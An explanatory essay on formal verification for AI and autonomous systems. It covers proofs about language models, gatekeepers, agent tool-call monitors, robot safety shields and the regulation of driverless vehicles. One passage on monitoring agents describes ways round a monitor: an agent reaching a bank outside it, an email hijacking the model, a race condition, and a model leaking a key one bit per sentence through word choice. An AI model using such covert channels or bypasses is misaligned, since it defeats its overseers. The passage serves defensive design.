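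This approach can address slow harms that no current theorem covers, and it doesn't depend on users flagging videos, but it can take years. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) notes that the November finding closely matches research by Amnesty International, which first published on the problem three years earlier. Dittmer wants binding design rules instead of quick fixes.

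Engineers could also try to prove that a recommendation system follows a precise rule, such as an hourly cap on dieting videos, but only studies of real users could show whether the cap is low enough.

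## Do the methods reach general-purpose AI models?

The systems covered so far each have one job, such as steering a car or ranking videos. Companies now let general-purpose models choose actions too. A large language model can read email, write programs and make payments, and a vision-language model can turn a camera image and a spoken request into a robot's next movement. Nobody can yet prove that such a model is safe as a whole. Engineers can prove properties only of the programs it writes and of the limits that other software places on its actions.

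### What changes with a language model

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, each a physical quantity with a known range. A language model's input is text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The main obstacle is that nobody can describe the dangerous texts with a few inequalities. The number of inputs matters less, since the braking proof covers infinitely many speeds. Regions of "nearly identical" inputs don't help much, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

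General-purpose models also have no fixed task. An assistant might book flights and then edit a database, and the right action in each case depends on what its user wanted. No list of properties written in advance can cover everything users might want.

The length of a language model's answers is another problem. The model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the network, so errors accumulate in a proof about the whole answer as they do in a closed-loop proof over 500 steps.

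Most current language models are transformers, which are also harder to verify because they repeatedly multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier can remove the approximation error for a ReLU by splitting it into two linear cases, but a product stays curved however often it is split. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds show only that xy is between 0 and 0.5 when both equal 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, and repeated halving shrinks it further but never removes it.

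The vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition had at most 76,000 weights, and the winning tool still left 75 of the 200 questions about them unanswered. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 2.3 million times as many. The 200 questions also concerned only local robustness. A similar proof for a language model might show that its next token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly, but not that the answer is true or harmless. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) concludes that all existing verifiers are still limited to models far smaller than modern general-purpose ones.

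### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

One response is to leave the model unverified and prove something about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that this requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The two-car theorem has all three, but they can be hard to supply for a chatbot that gives advice.

| Part | What it provides | Two-car theorem | Chatbot |
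|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen as a result of each output | Equations of motion and limits on braking | How people would act on the advice, and what would follow |
| Specification | Which outcomes are acceptable | The follower stays behind the leader | The advice harms nobody |
| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure | A proof in KeYmaera | No known method |

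This proposal differs from ordinary network verification because it includes a world model. The model lets engineers prove that a network's outputs lead to acceptable results, rather than only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, over-approximate those effects.

Suppose an AI model plans the next hour of a power grid's operation and submits the plan with a proof that the grid stays within its limits in the world model. A small program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Because the gatekeeper checks only the proof, the AI model can be any size and need not be interpretable. If the grid then behaves in a way the world model ruled out, a backup controller takes over. Planning one hour at a time makes the proof easier because it covers fewer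 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models starts with having no model, moves up through simulators that nobody can inspect and models that experts have fully audited, and ends with models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. They count only the top three of the eleven verifier levels as strong guarantees, and all three put a known limit on what the verifier might have missed.

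### Proofs that hardware enforces

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They argued that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

They propose that powerful chips run only programs that come with a proof of compliance with agreed rules. Other machines would have similar restrictions. Terrorists who wanted to release a virus, for example, would need software to design it, chips to run that software, a machine to synthesise the DNA and drones to spread the virus, and each of these would require its own proof of safety.

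They also expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy will be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would learn to do a task, and other AI tools would rewrite its method as code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a network learned to add numbers and an automated tool extracted its method as Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition has a short exact description, but recognising a pedestrian may not, in which case there would be no simple program to extract.

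The argument about impossibility also has a gap, because a theorem rules out an action only in the model. A capable attacker would look for places where the machine differs from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. For example, a program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can sometimes flip bits in the next row. Tegmark and Omohundro favour extending the proofs down to the hardware, which makes the model more accurate but also much larger.

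### What the critics dispute

Some critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

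(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. An agent that acts once a second reaches 10,000 steps in under three hours, so either the model has to be very accurate or the plans have to be short. Someone also has to establish ε, which is hardest in situations nobody has seen before.

Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply seems weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, which may require a much better model. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model.

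Finally, they note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches assume less than others. For example, engineers who test a car on real ice don't have to describe the ice with equations.

Dickson also argues that even complete rules would not be enough, because software would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. For many machines, a range of possible values is enough. If the distance between the vehicle and point m, before which it must stop, is measured only to within 5 metres, the vehicle can stop accelerating 5 metres earlier, and the braking theorem still holds. But there is no comparable margin for deciding whether a new molecule is poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

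The remaining premise is that nobody can specify harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept for chatbots. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the model "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. Engineers could instead use something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints by making them harder to file.

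When a part of a system can't be specified exactly, proponents' best answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. "The car touches nobody" is fairly exact, even though the car's pedestrian detector has no exact specification. Engineers can also choose rules that are stricter than necessary. Both approaches work well when the harm is physical and close by, but much less well when it results from what people do with information.

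A dispute about DNA shows how much the choice of specification matters. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined design software that would release only molecules provably safe for humans. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that such a proof would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Defenders reply that a DNA synthesiser needs only to check each order against a list of sequences that a safety board has approved. Engineers could probably prove today that a synthesiser does this, but that gives up the original, much stronger claim that the molecules are safe. The rule would also block every new medicine until the board had approved its sequence, and safety would depend on the board's judgement.

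### Provable safety "modulo assumptions"

In 2024, advocates and sceptics debated online whether self-driving cars could be provably safe. One advocate suggested building a car on a verified operating-system kernel, measuring how often its sensors fail, and using simple verified code to make the learned driver follow the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The advocate initially claimed that if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

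A sceptic listed other causes of accidents. The road might be more slippery than the car had estimated, the software might misread the layout of the road, or an obstruction might force the car off it. The advocate then changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and lightning strikes. Another participant doubted that a simple gate could work, because it would either forbid so much that the car couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody had proved safe.

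A machine-learning researcher argued that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a car, for example, would have to recognise every kind of novelty. The researcher suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if the stated assumptions do. Progress would then be measured by how far engineers can reduce those assumptions. The advocate agreed and changed the title of the proposal.

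The new name is more accurate, and it turns a dispute about whether cars can be "provably safe" into questions that engineers can investigate. If a theorem about a car's safety assumes a dry road, they can try to extend it to wet roads. But a shorter list of assumptions isn't always better, because the single assumption "the perception system is correct" hides more risk than a page of detailed ones.

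### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), initially directed by David Dalrymple. The original plan was to have AI produce solutions with mathematical guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

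ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the plan in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

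The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates on cybersecurity. It funds some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and air traffic control as a demonstration.

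The programme has funded more than 20 theory projects, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Another team interviewed over 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. So far, the results appear to be mainly theory, models and tools, with no general-purpose AI system in service under a guarantee. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive, and the programme's change of direction supports this. Tegmark would solve the problem by outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as drugs without safety data are illegal.

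### Proving the code a model writes

A proof checker works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. This is why AI-written code is the most successful target so far, as the recent proofs for Signal and the fuzz-tested libraries show. The specification can be exact, and the world model describes a processor.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The new program should behave like the old one and be free of certain security flaws, but these requirements can conflict. If a long input makes the C program overwrite its own memory, a faithful translation would have to do the same. Engineers therefore have to require the same behavior only for inputs that the old program handles properly, and decide what the new one should do with the rest.

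A translated program could also return all the right results and secretly send a copy to a stranger, unless the specification forbids network access.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts through tools, such as functions that send an email or make a payment. Each call has a name and a few exact values, so ordinary code can check the call before it runs. This check is a runtime monitor for software, and the proof that it is correct can be short.

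Suppose an office agent may spend at most £500 a day. The monitor keeps a running total T and permits a payment of p pounds only if

T + p ≤ 500

It then adds p to T. The invariant is that T never exceeds 500. It holds in the morning, when T is zero, and every permitted payment preserves it. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if the company replaces the model or a malicious email takes control of it.

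To enforce real policies, the monitor must also keep track of earlier actions. A rule might forbid emails to outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file. The monitor sets a flag when the agent opens such a file and then blocks those emails. A model checker can search all the combinations, as it did for the train door.

It can also find timing errors. Suppose T is 300 and two copies of the agent each request £150 at the same time. If the monitor checks both requests before it updates T, each appears to bring T to 450, but together they bring it to 600. Making the check and the update a single step prevents this error.

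These guarantees depend on every action passing through the monitor. An agent that can run any program on a computer might reach the bank's website without going through the monitor, so engineers have to restrict that ability as well. Someone also has to label the confidential files correctly. A permitted call can still do harm, for example by paying £400 to a fraudster.

Free text is much harder to check than a payment. A model could encode a secret so that a simple filter doesn't recognise it. Even in ordinary prose, a model can pass on one bit per sentence by choosing between two equally natural wordings, so 128 sentences are enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key. The safest rule is often to control who receives the text instead of trying to prove what it means.

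### A small verified module inside a robot

Corsi and colleagues apply a similar separation to robots. In their design, called FEARL, a large controller summarises the camera image and the instruction as a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module receives this list along with readings from simple sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units, which makes it small enough to verify.

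A typical property is that the robot must not drive forward when the lidar shows an obstacle close ahead. The verifier lets the controller's numbers take any values from −1 to 1, so the proof covers anything the large model might output, however wrong. Developers could retrain the controller without repeating the proof, as long as they left the safety module unchanged.

The verifier divides the module's possible inputs into regions where it has established the property and regions where it hasn't. In the established regions, the robot carries out the module's action directly. In the other regions, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The researchers tested this in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, an indoor wheeled robot with two different controllers, and an outdoor four-legged robot.

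| Task | Inputs certified | Time to certify | Success without shield → with | Violations without shield → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional task | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

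The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but the off-the-shelf vision-language-action model's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. Even a few replacements can therefore disrupt a task considerably.

On a real indoor robot, 11 of 18 runs succeeded with the shield, and 11 of 18 succeeded without it. Five of the runs without the shield ended in a collision, compared with none of the runs with it. This is encouraging, but after only 18 collision-free runs, we can be 95% confident only that the collision rate with the shield is below about 15%.

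The certificate is statistical. In the simulations, the verifier aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs violate the property. A robot that often encounters the violating inputs could fail more than 0.5% of the time, and the researchers' bound on violations accounts for this. The proof also concerns sensor readings, not objects. The indoor robot's 11 lidar beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves about 31 centimetres between neighbouring beams at a distance of one metre, enough room for a chair leg. The method can't yet express rules that depend on understanding a scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

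### Where AI-written proofs help

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. They considered the last two the hardest. AI can now do both for large programs, as they forecast, so a gatekeeper that requires a proof with every plan is much more practical than it was then.

AI's skill at proofs is less useful for verifying the large models themselves, because they still lack exact specifications and parts that people can interpret. AI may help indirectly by writing ordinary code that does part of a network's job.

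AI can help build world models by writing detailed simulations and proving that a simple model safely over-approximates a complicated one. But only measurements can show whether either model matches a real power grid or a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI propose rules for a specification, criticise them and find cases where two candidate rules give different results. For the office agent, the AI might find that only one of two draft policies counts refunds towards the £500 limit. A person still has to decide which policy the company wants. Ammann describes work in ARIA's programme on tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases in specifications.

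## What evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators usually ask for test results, design documents and field data before approving an autonomous system, and approval rarely depends on a mathematical proof. More of them now want the developer to combine this evidence in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Formal methods are one of the seven families of evidence in their classification.

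### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a university wants to run a small shuttle along a fenced campus road. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this road, in dry daylight, at up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The university and the regulator agree that "acceptably safe" means the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path at most once in ten years.

The shuttle reacts within half a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 7.5 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop from top speed. A person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers another 5 metres in that time, so the shuttle has to detect people at least 12.5 metres ahead. The top claim depends on six smaller ones.

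| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The control software brakes in time for anyone reported at 12.5 metres | A proof like the one for the vehicle that must stop before point m |
| The brakes deliver at least 2.5 metres per second squared | Track tests with a full load and worn pads, in which the weakest of 300 stops reached 3.2 |
| Nobody can enter the shuttle's path closer than 12.5 metres | Fences, gates at the crossings and a site inspection |
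| The learned detector reports everyone in the path in time | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| The shuttle runs only in dry daylight | A proof that the software refuses to start a trip if the rain or light sensor is out of range, and tests of both sensors |
| All of this stays true in service | Field data on brake wear, hard stops and near misses |

The proof in the top row assumes that the brakes, the fences and the detector work as described. The safety case turns each assumption into a claim that needs its own evidence, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a theorem alone.

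The detector's test results are a weak point. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If the shuttle has to brake for someone 20 times a day, that could mean a miss every 50 days. Supporting the ten-year target by testing the detector alone would take about 219,000 encounters without a miss, and the university would have to repeat them after retraining the detector.

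The university could add a separate emergency brake that uses lidar and conventional code. If this brake also missed at most one person in 1,000, and the two systems failed independently, both would miss the same person about once in 137 years. But the university would also need evidence that the failures are independent, since someone in dark clothing may be hard for both a camera and a lidar to detect.

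A reviewer also has to look for missing claims. For example, no claim in the table rules out the doors closing on a passenger's arm. Independent review is important because the developer writes the safety case and has a reason to want it accepted.

Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional approach works less well for general-purpose AI. Evidence about a conventional system usually stays valid until its design changes. Developers of generative models discover many capabilities only after training, often have no agreed right answers to test against, and may depend on a supplier that updates the model without notice.

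### Aviation standards

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It bases the required effort on the worst effect a software failure could have. Level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while Level D, for minor effects, has 26. Most of the objectives concern the chain from requirements to code to tests.

DO-333, a supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, lets developers meet some of the standard's objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. A proof can then replace tests such as those that check whether a function meets its detailed requirements. Developers still have to run some tests on the real computer, because the proof may rely on an inaccurate model of it. Airbus had already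 replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 under the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B.

Learned components break the chain of traceability because nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. According to Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded that existing aviation standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Their joint committee, created in 2019, is writing a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

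The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by dividing a system's requirements into smaller ones. It therefore wants evidence about the training process as well as the finished model. Applicants should be able to explain how they chose and labelled the data, why the data represent the intended operating conditions, and how well the model performs on new or disturbed inputs. They also need a plan for detecting any decline in performance in service.

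A network verifier could provide evidence that a network is robust to disturbed inputs. EASA and Collins Aerospace explored this in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods satisfy EASA's objectives. Applicants therefore can't know in advance how much weight EASA will give a proof.

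The guidance is also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published a third issue of its AI concept paper for comment. EASA says this issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to the most automated systems. Those systems may operate with little or no human intervention, so they are the closest to the autonomous systems discussed here.

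### Standards for cars

Four standards divide up the problem for cars.

| Standard | What it addresses | Where a proof counts | Where learned components cause difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Harm from faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug | As a recommended way to verify software in the two highest risk classes | Engineers can't write full requirements for a trained network |
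| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a fault, such as a camera that low sun dazzles | For showing that the car responds safely in every case of a stated model | Nobody can list every situation in which a network will fail |
| UL 4600 (2020, since revised) | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | As evidence for any claim it supports | Developers must argue that the training data and tests are adequate |
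| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors by AI components in road vehicles | As evidence for a narrow claim, such as robustness | The step from good data to safe behaviour still rests on argument and testing |

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a class from A to D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Even for class D, it recommends formal verification but does not require it. This process would suit the shuttle's braking software well but not its detector, because the detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part of it works as built.

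ISO 21448 covers that case. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and find the unknown ones. A proof can help with the known hazards, but it can't show that the list of hazards is complete. Holland & Knight (2026) report that NHTSA used the same term when it wrote to developers on July 8, 2026 about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency" instead of a rare edge case.

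UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data, training and monitoring for AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full standard.

### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and the other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the United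 States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. The rules will bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA turns them into federal rules.

A manufacturer needs a safety case, a safety management system, and a plan for monitoring its vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

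A proof can therefore support a safety case under these rules, but the rules don't require one. *Automated vehicles*, a UK government consultation paper from June 2026, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the type approval regulation to come into force.

### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must judge this with the help of a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft with ten principles on June 17, 2026, and the consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. When the draft appeared, the government had not yet consulted on the details of the authorisation process.

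The Act aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 39% of respondents opposed this standard, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Members of the public in workshops often found the phrase ambiguous.

The British government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to provide enough data and collision figures arrive only after the authorisation decision. The draft therefore describes behaviour that officials can test before that decision. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for commercial pilot schemes.

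Some of the principles are much easier to formalise than others. Engineers could prove that software never starts a trip outside an approved area, assuming its position reading is correct. They would have to agree on a definition of "predictable" before they could prove that a car behaves predictably.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

No federal standard sets a level of performance for automated driving. NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026, that it would begin writing one. By law, such a standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the standard.

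The requirement for objective terms could favour formal specifications. Two reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a vehicle followed a rule such as "stay stopped until the school bus has turned off its lights". It is difficult, however, to write enough such rules to cover good driving.

Congress has considered safety cases as well. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House on February 5, 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare one and make it available to regulators, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A May draft of the BUILD 250 Act would require one for automated commercial vehicles. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, written after NHTSA's decisions in July, describes the efforts in Congress as apparently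 stalled.

California already requires a safety case. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and some provisions took effect later. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to describe evidence of functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The first three correspond closely to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The rules refer to "relevant standards and best practices" and do not require formal proof.

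The department can consult outside experts, and it has wide discretion. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that a permit depends on the absence of "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. The department rejected some commenters' objection that California was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case covers.

After approval, a company that wants to change certain operating conditions has to update its safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. The department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, and can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard".

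### What evidence carried actual approvals?

The Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it could not meet every federal standard. NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially.

In deciding on Zoox's exemption, NHTSA judged whether the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the safety standards, for instance in how well it brakes, not how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the agency still wanted to make sure the system would "operate appropriately".

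NHTSA therefore attached conditions. According to Baker Donelson, Zoox must have remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather, disclose major software releases and report operational problems every month. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent risk. These conditions can help the agency find a fault and limit the harm it causes, but the agency gets the evidence about driving after deployment.

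Waymo's crash record is some evidence that autonomous vehicles can be safe, so Cathy Chase, who heads a road-safety group, went too far when she told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that they are. But it is little evidence about the software of a different company, such as Zoox, which had a demonstration fleet of only 105 vehicles.

Cruise received its California permit for driverless commercial service in September 2021, under older rules that required companies to summarise their tests and certify that they were satisfied their vehicles were safe. The state suspended the permit in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, behaviour that the tests had not exposed.

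Germany's approval of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 relied on more specific tests. This system drives on motorways in slow traffic and, like most such systems, relies partly on learned perception. Regulators approved it under UN Regulation 157, which combines track tests, a road test and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. One requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in. If the speed difference is v metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds

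v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The limit applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The rule is precise enough for engineers to prove that a planner obeys it, given correct information about the other car, but the regulation accepts tests and an audit as evidence.

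Statistics alone were strong evidence for one medical device. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The trial worked because the disease is common and experts can establish each patient's correct diagnosis. A study of that size would not work for fatal crashes, because they are far too rare.

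None of these four approvals required a formal proof about the learned part, and none is known to have relied on one. The proofs regulators have accepted, such as those for the Paris metro and Airbus, were about conventional software.

### Should proof be a condition of approval?

Tegmark's proposal to outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds is an extreme form of requiring proof. A narrower requirement for vehicles would cover rare situations that road tests miss and give regulators explicit assumptions to challenge. Cost is also less of an objection now that AI can write most of a proof about conventional code.

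Opponents of compulsory proof argue that it would favour what is provable over what is safe. For example, the campus shuttle might have a choice of two detectors. One is small enough to verify for robustness and misses one person in 500. The other is too large to verify and misses one in 5,000. With 20 encounters a day, the first would miss someone every 25 days on average, and the second every 250 days. A rule that required a robustness proof would allow only the first detector, even though it is worse at finding pedestrians, because robustness is a separate property from detection accuracy.

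Developers could satisfy a rule requiring a safety proof by choosing convenient assumptions, such as that the system perceives its surroundings correctly. Work on the proof could then take time away from problems that are hard to formalise, such as closed lanes and emergency scenes.

These objections rule out requiring a proof of the whole system today. Nobody can supply one for a full-size perception network on real roads, so the rule would remove every robotaxi, including those that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The objections are much weaker against a requirement limited to parts with exact specifications, such as emergency braking or the logic that keeps a car stopped at a school bus. For these parts, the provable designs are largely the safe ones, as long as the developer must also give evidence for each assumption.

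Even a limited proof requirement needs people who can judge whether a specification is right, and a regulator without them might approve a valid proof of the wrong rule. DO-333 suggests a gentler start, in which regulators accept a sound proof in place of some tests but don't require one. A company raising its shuttle's top speed could prove that the braking rule still works at the new speed, then use its tests to check that the detector's range is long enough.
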